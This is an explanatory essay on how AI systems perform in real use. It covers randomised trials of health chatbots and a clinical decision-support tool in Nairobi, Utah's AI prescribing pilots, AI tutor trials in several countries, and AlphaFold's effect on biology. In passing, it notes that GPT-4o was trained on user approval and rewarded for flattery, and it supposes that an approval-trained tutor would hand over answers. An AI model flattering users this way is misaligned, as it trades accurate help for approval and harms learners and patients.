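The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from users who left out important information. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains that lasted an hour, but not where they were or how often they came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones. A doctor would have asked for the missing details, and Bean argues that chatbots should too.

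People also lost information that the chatbots gave them. Chatbots often suggested the right diagnosis at some point, but by the end of the chat the person no longer considered it a real possibility, according to *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025). *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (University of Oxford, 2026) explains that replies often mixed good and bad advice, which people struggled to tell apart.

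Two participants given the same brain haemorrhage scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. One described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room. The other described the worst headache ever, which had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care. Bean takes this as evidence that tiny changes in wording make a big difference. That is partly true, but the first participant also left out the sudden onset, a classic warning sign of this kind of haemorrhage. GPT-4o still made a serious mistake, because a headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, and it didn't ask how the headache had started.

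Developers can't easily find these problems by having another chatbot play the patient. Blackburn reports that the models did far better with simulated patients than with real people. This supports Mondal and Bhardwaj's caution about relying on uncalibrated simulated users.

The trial has two important limits. The participants were dealing with made-up illnesses, and someone with a real pain knows where it hurts and has more reason to keep asking questions. The models tested are also old. OpenAI told the New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Star, that its current models are significantly better at health questions and roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That should help with missing information. But these are the company's own claims about the chatbot's behavior, and they don't show whether people now make better decisions. The Oxford team plans to repeat the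 study in other countries and languages, and over time.

### A second opinion for clinicians in Nairobi

A trained clinician should describe symptoms and judge advice better than a member of the public. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check its clinicians' work. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship.

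The tool runs GPT-4o in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell if it has advice the clinician may choose to read. For serious concerns, it shows a red warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which a red warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

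From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covers 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

After a one-month trial period, Penda began coaching its clinicians. The table shows how much less often the raters found errors when clinicians had the tool.

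| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began | Errors avoided per 100 visits after coaching began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% | 8.8 |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 7.2 |

These are large improvements for a tool that only comments on someone else's work. However, the raters saw only what clinicians had written down, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care. This is most likely for history-taking, where a clinician could ask the right question and fail to record the answer. Fuller notes are less likely to explain the treatment results, which include fewer prescriptions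 for the wrong medicine.

The raters also agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

### The work of getting clinicians to use it

An earlier version of AI Consult ran only when clinicians clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice. Penda therefore made the new version run automatically, but at first, clinicians who could see its warnings left serious problems unresolved almost as often as clinicians who couldn't. Both groups did so in 35 to 40% of visits.

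Some of the reasons were technical. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool was often so slow that its advice arrived too late, so they cut the average response time to under three seconds. Other problems came from habit, such as some clinicians writing up a visit only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda coached them to write during the visit, appointed an experienced user at each clinic to help colleagues, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red warnings then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it.

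Clinicians also seem to have learned from the warnings. The share of visits that triggered a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among those with AI Consult but hardly changed among the others. This is encouraging because people often worry that AI will erode professional skills, but the study doesn't show how much of the improvement would last if Penda switched the tool off.

The coaching, the faster responses and the extra practice probably all contributed to the larger effect in the later weeks. A company that installed the same model without this work might see results closer to the first month's.

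### What happened to the patients

Penda called patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the non-AI group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients have no recorded answer.

The error figures help explain why the difference was so small. If 7.2 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits is a 13% reduction, the raters must have found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI. Yet about 96% of those patients felt better a week later. Most of the errors must either have been too minor to affect recovery within a week or have involved patients who would have recovered anyway. Some errors cause harm later or to other people. An unnecessary antibiotic, for instance, may do the patient no obvious harm but contributes to drug resistance, an externality.

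A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), used patients' health as its main measure. This randomised trial ran at Penda's 16 clinics from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient had died or still had symptoms.

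Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but this figure is adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians and is not statistically significant. Adjusting is reasonable because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. But a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that AI Consult did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest.

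The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²,

where *p* is the usual failure rate and *d* is the change to be detected. With *p* at 2% and about 4,700 patients in each group, a trial can reliably detect a fall of about 0.8 percentage points, from 2.0% to 1.2%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. By the same formula, that many could reveal a fall of 0.2 points. Both estimates are somewhat optimistic, since patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

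Even a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the treatment failure rate could be worth having. AI Consult cost four cents per patient to run, or $16,000 over Penda's 400,000 visits a year. A fall of that size would mean 800 fewer treatment failures, at $20 for each one prevented. This estimate leaves out the cost of building the tool and coaching the staff, and nobody knows whether the tool would prevent those failures.

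Clinicians with access to AI again documented better decisions, according to reviewers of 2,000 records, who were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. However, access to AI hardly changed antibiotic prescribing for patients with fever or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure.

Clinicians often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice justified only 28% of the time. Unlike the first study, this one offered no extra incentives to use the tool, so a trial with coaching might have found a larger effect.

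The trial could also have underestimated the benefit because it began four days after the first study ended, in the same network of clinics. Some clinicians in the control group may have used AI Consult until just before the trial and remembered what they had learned from it.

### People who would otherwise see no doctor

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average for the mostly rich countries of the OECD. For someone who can't get to a clinic, advice that is worse than a doctor's might be much better than nothing. The Nairobi studies can't test this because all their patients had already reached a clinic. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in them, thinks AI may have its biggest effect on access to care, for example by drafting notes so that clinicians can see more patients.

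A tool that improves care can also reduce access if it slows clinicians down. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. If visits take a quarter longer at a busy clinic, some people could wait for hours or leave without being seen. The later trial is more reassuring because the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

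The Oxford trial is a reason not to assume that a chatbot is better than no doctor. Its participants had to decide what to do without a doctor, and the chatbots didn't help. But the participants had search engines and the National Health Service website, so people with fewer sources of information might gain more from a chatbot. Rebecca Payne, the family doctor who led the trial's clinical work, told Blackburn that AI won't make up for a shortage of health workers.

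### What sellers have to prove

A company can offer the public a chatbot that answers health questions without first running a trial like Oxford's. OpenAI announced its ChatGPT Health service a month before the Oxford paper came out, according to AAP's *Not a real doctor*. In the United States and Europe, the rules for medical software depend largely on what its maker says it is for, so a general-purpose chatbot can often fall outside them.

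American law also treats advice to professionals more leniently than advice to patients. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that makes recommendations to a clinician is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the clinician can check the reasons behind them. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. This makes it easier to sell a clinician's assistant than an AI that treats people by itself, even where patients have no clinician.

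Sellers get clearance for many medical devices in the United States by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For software that reads scans, a test of accuracy on stored images may be enough. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to improve accuracy and much less reason to pay for a trial that measures patients' health, which might need 100,000 people and could find no benefit.

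Insurers and hospitals can ask for more evidence than test scores. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, has usually required evidence of a substantial clinical improvement before paying extra for a new hospital technology. Most software gets no separate payment, so the seller has to convince a hospital that the software will save staff time or bring in money. This favours tools for writing notes or processing bills over a tool that prevents strokes ten years later, when the patient may have a different insurer.

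Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult reduced spending on antibiotics by 15 cents per patient, nearly four times its running cost. The clinic pays for the AI, but much of the saving probably goes to patients and their insurers, while the clinic's own pharmacy sells less.

Keeping patients happy can also conflict with treating them well. In Korom and colleagues' study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. The researchers suspect that patients go elsewhere when they don't get the medicine they expected. A clinic that judged its AI by how many patients stayed could reward inappropriate prescriptions, much as OpenAI rewarded flattery.

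### Utah's staged permission to prescribe

Utah lets companies try out medical AI before proving that it works, under close supervision at first. *Regulatory Relief Process*, from the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, describes a programme in which companies negotiate temporary terms with the state. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Utah made exceptions for the first prescribing pilot to several rules, including those on professional licences and telehealth prescribing, and intends to present the results to legislators.

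That pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, for $4 each. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI may act alone, and a random 10% or so of later renewals get a safety review, as Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains.

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. Utah approved two other pilots at about the same time, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy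 care plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

These checks can catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If a physician reviews *n* decisions and finds no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. That is 1.2% after 250 renewals and 3% after 100 acne patients. To show that serious errors happen less than once in 1,000 cases, physicians would have to review about 3,000 cases without finding any. If they reviewed 10% of renewals, reaching that number would take 30,000 renewals. The risk of missing rare errors may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for blood thinners.

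Physician review measures whether a doctor agrees with the AI, which is closer to a benchmark than to a health outcome. In the Doctronic pilot, Utah also plans to measure whether patients take their medicine, how easily they get it, what it costs and whether anyone is harmed, according to MeriTalk SLG. To learn whether the AI caused any improvement, the state would need a comparison group, because people who sign up for a prescription renewal service may already be more careful about taking their medicine.

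The physician Eric Bressman calls Utah's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in the title of *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). The approach still gives companies a reason to collect evidence from real patients, which a benchmark score does not. It also encourages them to start with narrow, routine products such as prescription renewals and acne creams, where mistakes are usually easy to notice and reverse. MAI-DxO, by contrast, was built for patients with rare diseases, where an ordinary doctor would find the AI's advice hardest to check.

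## AI tutors and what students learn

An AI tutor is supposed to leave students able to solve problems without it, whereas a medical AI succeeds if patients recover, even if they still need it next time. Testing whether the tutor itself gets the right answer therefore measures little of its value. Results from several large randomised trials of AI tutors range from a clear gain to a large apparent loss. In one of these trials, two versions of the same model had different effects on exam scores.

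### How to test teaching ability

If a student asks a chatbot to solve 3*x* + 7 = 22 and it replies "*x* = 5", the reply is correct, but the student has learned almost nothing. A good tutor might ask the student what to subtract first. A tutor would get no credit for asking this on a benchmark that compares final answers.

Developers also ask experts to rate tutoring conversations against a list of things good teachers do, such as guiding students and correcting their mistakes. Google reports that experts preferred LearnLM, its AI for teaching, on qualities like these. Another method is to sort a tutor's messages by type. Google used one of its other models to sort the messages that Gemini, its general AI model, sent in a trial in Sierra Leone. That model classified 76.4% of them as asking questions that led the student towards a solution and 2.1% as simply giving one.

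Such ratings measure teaching more directly than an accuracy score does, but they are still a proxy, because a student can answer an excellent question with "idk". *StudentBench* (2026) instead scores AI tutors by how much their students learn. It randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, tested them before and after, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. But students who accept an invitation to tutoring are probably more willing to work than a class of 13-year-olds, so the study can't show how often a typical class would use the tutor.

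### Effect sizes and uptake

Trials use different tests, so researchers usually express results in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread:

effect size = (average score with the tutor − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of scores.

If the standard deviation is 16 marks, a gain of four marks is 0.25 SD, which would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an average effect of about 0.3 SD for tutoring programmes and 0.05 to 0.20 SD for most older mathematics software.

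Researchers often translate effect sizes into months of schooling, which can be misleading. Accelerate, a nonprofit research organisation, equated 0.11 SD with three months of learning in one study, while Google equated 0.258 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years in another. Google's effect is little more than twice as large, but it was converted into five to seven times as much schooling. The conversion depends on how much students normally learn in a year, so the same effect equals more months of schooling where students normally learn less.

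The average effect also depends on uptake. If *u* is the share of students who use a tutor, then

overall effect = *u* × effect on users + (1 − *u*) × effect on non-users.

Suppose a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.25 standard deviations (SD), 20% of the students offered it use it, and the others are unaffected. The average effect across everyone offered the tutor is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 SD. Getting 40% of students to use it would raise the average as much as doubling its effect on the 20%.

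Uptake is often even lower. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use educational software as directed. At that rate, an effect of 0.25 SD would shrink to about 0.01 SD when averaged over all students. Reserving time for the software may not be enough. In two trials of an AI reading programme reported in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the children working without a human tutor never used it, although their schools had set aside time. The rest averaged two to five minutes a week.

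### Practice and exam scores in Turkey

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial from the University of Pennsylvania with about 1,000 Turkish high school students practising mathematics. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and a third practised without AI.

Students using the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than the group without AI, and those using the hint version scored 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without AI. The ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, equivalent to about 50 marks instead of 60. The hint version largely avoided this loss. The title of Ramirez (2026), *GPT-4 Made Students 127% Better at Homework and 17% Worse at Math*, combines the hint group's practice gain with the ordinary chatbot group's exam loss.

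The ordinary chatbot harmed students' learning, and the other version more than doubled practice scores without clearly improving exam scores. A company that measured only practice scores would have thought both were very successful. Asking students would not have revealed the problem either, because those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less.

### Lessons led by teachers in Sierra Leone

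Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools. Google and Fab AI, an educational technology organisation, ran the trial with support from Google.org and the Gates Foundation. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the goals and wrote the opening prompts. Students worked in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes, and the class then discussed what it had learned. The other classes had their usual lessons.

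Uptake was very high, with 69% of students reaching the planned 12 hours. Scores rose by 0.258 SD across all students in the Gemini classes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be negligible, very large, or somewhere in between. Google also estimates a gain of 0.380 SD for students who completed the 12 hours. That is close to 0.258 ÷ 0.69, the figure the uptake formula gives if the other students in those classes gained nothing. But a student who used Gemini for ten hours probably gained something too, so 0.380 is likely too high.

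Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. By Google's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation (SD) above average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started equally far below average gained about 0.06 SD. Eighth graders gained about 0.35 SD, but seventh graders did slightly worse with Gemini than without it (−0.08 SD). Only 16 of the 48 classes were in seventh grade, so the seventh-grade result may not hold elsewhere, but it gives schools a reason not to assume that the average gain applies to their younger students.

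The trial can't separate Gemini's effect from that of the rest of the lesson. Classes that used Gemini also got tablets or computers, pair work and a set lesson structure, and a monitor at each school charged the devices and fixed technical problems. Google itself says that the intervention was "not a technological fix" and that the teachers' work was essential.

### Remedial mathematics in Tennessee

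Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, for two school years. In 18 middle schools, they randomly chose grades in which students who were behind in mathematics would use Khan Academy during daily remedial sessions. Students could open Khanmigo with one click, and it gave hints and questions instead of answers. A private foundation, two Canadian research councils and the research network J-PAL funded the study. Khan Academy supplied data and guidance on its platform, but founder Sal Khan says it had no part in designing or running the trial.

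Students practised for about 30 minutes a week, and their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. Some students assigned to the programme left its remedial sessions as they improved. Adjusting for this gives 0.14 SD for a full year of participation in the second year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan calls 0.14 the number to "anchor on". It is a fair estimate for the whole programme but weak evidence about the AI tutor, Khanmigo, because participating meant practising on Khan Academy with or without it.

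Most students hardly talked to the tutor. Although 96% tried it, the median student contacted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages students sent, 39% were bare answers to its questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gain per hour was also similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI. Oreopoulos and Low therefore credit the gains mainly to structured practice, though they can't rule out that Khanmigo helped somewhat.

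The programme was still good value. A licence cost about $15 per student per year and the programme raised scores by 0.062 SD a year, so each 0.1 SD cost roughly $24. If human tutoring costs $3,000 and raises scores by 0.3 SD, each 0.1 SD costs $1,000. However, the $15 excludes the cost of the teachers who already supervised the sessions, and a school can't expect five times the gain from buying one student five licences.

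### The University of Maryland's study assistant

The University of Maryland built a study assistant based on GPT-4o, and its provost asked for a trial before offering it to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports the results for 2,379 undergraduates. The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses for a semester. The provost is a co-author, and the university says a manager from its IT division helped run the study. The university was testing its own product, but because the result was unfavourable, this is unlikely to have biased the study in the product's favour.

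Where instructors taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower in the sections with the assistant. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 SD and not significant at the 5% level. Recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions and quizzes, fell by 0.90 SD. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have displaced other ways of learning.

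The uptake figures make that hard to believe. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students offered the assistant ever used it, and about 40% of those users had a single session. If the whole loss came from users, and uptake was the same in the courses compared, users must have lost an average of about 2.5 SD (0.37 ÷ 0.15). That would move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, in many cases after one session.

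More likely, the two groups of instructors differed by chance, for example in how strictly they graded or how much online work they set. With only 30 instructors, random assignment can easily leave such differences. Instructors may also have taught differently once they had the assistant, which could affect students who never opened it. Either way, the trial is weak evidence that using the assistant harms learning, but much better evidence that few students use such a tool when it is merely available.

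### Why the results differ

| Place | Who decided when to use the AI | What it did with answers | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | The researchers, in set practice sessions | Gave them, or gave only hints | Practice without AI | Exam scores 17% lower, or little changed with hints |
| Sierra Leone | Teachers, in half of the lessons | Mostly withheld them | Usual lessons | +0.26 SD after eight weeks |
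| Tennessee | Students, during supervised practice | Withheld them | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | +0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year |
| Maryland | Students | Gave them by default | Similar courses without the assistant | −0.37 SD after one semester |

Teachers seem to greatly affect how much students use AI tutors. Students in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours with Gemini in eight weeks, while those in Tennessee averaged about 11 hours on Khan Academy in the whole second year, mostly without talking to the AI. In Arizona, teachers assigned problems on a site called Goblins, and half of 6,000 students did at least two a week, according to Barshay. Those students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less, though they may simply have been more motivated.

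Instructors can also shape what the AI does. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that tools that instructors designed raised scores by 0.32 SD on assessments where students couldn't use AI, mostly supervised paper exams. Maryland's instructors could choose a mode that guided students instead of giving them answers, but only two had it switched on at the end of the semester.

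More adult involvement doesn't guarantee more learning. In the trials of the AI reading programme, adding a person to encourage the children increased their use of it by one to four minutes a week, but their reading scores did not improve.

The Turkish trial supports withholding answers, since its two chatbots ran on the same model, but it doesn't show that tutors should withhold all help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor from the start, or with one they could use only after reading by themselves. According to *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average, and students who had it from the start scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait. The students with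 access from the start asked for help whenever they got stuck. The reward for doing well in the exam may have given them a reason to use the tutor to understand the text.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with more than 6,000 Tennessee students. Some used an AI tutor that walked them through each mistake when they made it, and others used ordinary practice software. According to FutureEd, students without the AI saw a worked solution, which they could skim before moving on. Students with the AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. On a test a week later, the most encouraging results came from students who had the AI and also had to answer several questions correctly before moving on, but even those gains were marginally significant. A school that judged the software by the number of questions completed would have preferred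 the version without AI.

The comparison groups also affect the results. Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers, so there was probably more room for improvement than in Tennessee, where 14 of the 18 schools used other practice software in at least some of the comparison sessions. The choice of test also matters. Half of the questions in Sierra Leone covered topics taught during the trial, while Tennessee used a general mathematics test, which would show less of the effect of eight weeks of work on particular topics.

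None of the four trials shows whether the gains or losses last for years. Google tested students at the end of the eight weeks, and Oreopoulos and Low couldn't tell whether the small first-year gain survived the summer. Short-term results can look much better than later ones. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), a trial of AI suggestions for human tutors, found that students were four percentage points more likely to master the topic of a session, but roughly estimated that a whole year's use would raise scores on a year-end test by only 0.024 SD.

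### What students like and what schools buy

Students often use a tutor to get an answer with as little effort as possible. Researchers paraphrased one student as telling Khanmigo that there was no point in trying again after getting a problem wrong and that it should just give the answer. At Maryland, about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. MPT Solutions' *The AI Tutor Everyone Builds Is the One Students Ignore* describes a course in which 143 students sent its chatbot only 72 questions in a term, partly because they found general chatbots faster. This is a company blog, so it is weak evidence, but any tutor that withholds answers faces this problem because students can get them from ChatGPT in another window.

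A tutor trained on students' approval, as OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' approval, would probably give in quickly when students asked for answers. But students' habits may be easier to change than that suggests. In Sierra Leone, conversations in which students mainly wanted a solution fell from 25% of messages in the first week to 1% by late November. Teachers there also said that students rushed to class to use Gemini, so a tutor that asks a lot of questions isn't necessarily unpopular.

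Making students work can increase how much they use a product. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* describes a programming course in which an AI chose each student's next problem to match their ability. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten final exam than students who got the problems in a fixed order. They spent more time and made more attempts, though they didn't complete more problems. Some estimates equate the exam gain to six to nine months of schooling, which The Hechinger Report calls an eye-catching claim for a five-month course.

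Students seldom buy these products. A school district that pays $15 per student for a licence pays the same whether a student uses the tutor every day or never. The seller therefore has to persuade administrators, who may have little evidence besides usage figures and the seller's own research. Macmillan Learning, a publisher, studied whether students in 72 courses who regularly used its AI tutor got better grades. As with Goblins, regular users might have got better grades even without the tutor.

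Targeting usage is also risky. After finding that students rarely sought Khanmigo's help, Khan Academy redesigned it in 2026 to start automatically during practice. This may help students who don't know what to ask. But an earlier change, which opened the chat window by default, had no detectable effect on how often students wrote to the tutor. If a district counted every automatic start as use, its usage figures would rise even if students still ignored the tutor.

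Some schools prefer to pay for human help. An official in one district that is trying to limit screen time told LA School Report that extra help "has to come from a human teacher". This is reasonable for a district that can afford enough teachers, because human tutoring has larger proven effects. For a district that can't, the Tennessee results support using cheap, supervised practice software, but they don't yet justify paying extra for a chatbot.

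## Protein structure prediction and the use made of AlphaFold

Benchmarks for AI tutors measure little of what schools want. Biologists who study proteins have had a better benchmark since 1994, a contest called CASP. It scores predictions of a protein's three-dimensional shape, which is close to what these biologists need. AlphaFold 2, the program that won in 2020, became a free tool for biologists all over the world.

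A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually several hundred of them, that folds into a particular shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. The order of the amino acids is easy to work out from DNA, but the shape is harder to find. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that determining one structure by experiment takes months to years and may cost $100,000 or more. Scientists have done this for less than 0.1% of known proteins.

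### A contest with unpublished answers

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet released. Competitors receive the amino acid sequences and predict the structures. Independent assessors score the predictions against the real structures once these are available.

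To calculate the main score, GDT_TS, the assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one as closely as possible and measure how far each amino acid is from its proper place. Then

GDT_TS = (*P*1 + *P*2 + *P*4 + *P*8) ÷ 4,

where *P*1 is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the right position, *P*2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. Neighbouring amino acids in the chain are just under 4 ångströms apart. A prediction with 50%, 70%, 90% and 98% of its amino acids inside the four limits scores 77. CASP's assessors have long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy.

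This design makes contamination very unlikely because the answers aren't public when competitors train their models, whereas a coding test may use old bug fixes that a model has already seen. It also limits selective reporting. Competitors commit to their predictions before they can know the scores, so a company can't try dozens of variants on the test and announce only the best. It can still tune its method on old structures as often as it likes, but a method that fits them too closely will do badly on the new ones.

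CASP depends on laboratories that are willing to hold back their results, and it runs only every two years, which is slow by AI standards. Its targets are proteins that researchers chose to study and whose structures they were able to determine, so a high score is weaker evidence about proteins whose structures are hard to determine experimentally. The score also measures general accuracy, unlike some monsoon forecasts, which are designed around a decision that farmers have to make.

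### AlphaFold 2 and the free database

Through 2016, the winning teams' average scores at CASP rarely exceeded 40. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, averaged nearly 60 with the first AlphaFold in 2018 and nearly 90 with AlphaFold 2 in 2020. CASP's founder, John Moult, said the problem was "in some sense" solved. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

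AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to mutate together, they are probably close in the folded protein, and the model uses many such clues to predict the protein's shape. It learned to do this mostly from about 170,000 experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

The model also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, so a biologist can see which parts of a prediction to trust. But Hill and Stein cite a comparison of AlphaFold's predictions with about 100 experimental structures, which found that roughly 10% of the amino acids with very high confidence scores were meaningfully out of place.

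In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and, with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, a free database of about 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later the database had more than 200 million structures.

The benefit of the database, like that of the rewrite of Bun, depends on what people do with it. The cost of determining the same structures by experiment is a poor measure of that benefit. At $100,000 each, 200 million structures would cost $20 trillion, but nobody would have paid for most of them.

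Many biologists use AlphaFold. Jumper told Fortune (2025) that learning it is "just a part of training" for a molecular biologist. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) estimates that 218,000 articles use elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. It also gives a larger figure of 550,000 publications, which includes papers connected to AlphaFold only through other papers. Direct citations are much rarer. Hill and Stein found that about 2% of papers on proteins cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers by 2024, although scientists often fail to cite their tools. Use is higher among people who determine protein structures experimentally. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) links 20.5% of the experimental structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold 2.

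### What happened to the experiments

Laboratories have so far kept doing expensive experiments even though they can download a prediction for free. Hill and Stein counted the structures that scientists deposited between 2017 and early 2024 and found that the rate hardly changed after AlphaFold's release. Unfinished older projects don't fully explain this, because by the end of that period more than 60% of deposits used data collected after the release. Hill and Stein warn that some researchers may prefer to keep doing what they are trained to do, even where another experiment adds little.

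AlphaFold has changed how scientists determine protein structures by X-ray crystallography. In this method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and reconstruct its shape from the resulting pattern, which is much easier if they can start from the structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, scientists used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar solved structure than for other proteins. By early 2024, the gap was under ten points. When they used the shortcut on proteins with no similar solved structure and named their starting structure, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

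Ampudia Vicente and Richardson report that researchers building on AlphaFold 2 submit experimental structures at a 45 to 49% higher rate than others in structural biology. They try to match the two groups on their earlier careers, but early adopters of a new tool may be more productive anyway. Google DeepMind (2025) presents the result as an increase of over 40% in "novel" structures, but the figure covers all experimental structures. The finding that these researchers' structures tend to be more unusual is separate.

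A gain of this size could be real even though the field's total hardly changed. If AlphaFold users produced a fifth of all new structures and would have produced a third fewer without it, AlphaFold would have raised the total by only about 7%, which is easy to miss in a noisy series.

### Whether AlphaFold changed what scientists study

A model that learns from past research may predict best on heavily studied topics, and so draw scientists back to them. Mohnen and Gans (2026) test this in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in November. The June draft follows 530,495 proteins, all known before 2017, from 2017 to 2025.

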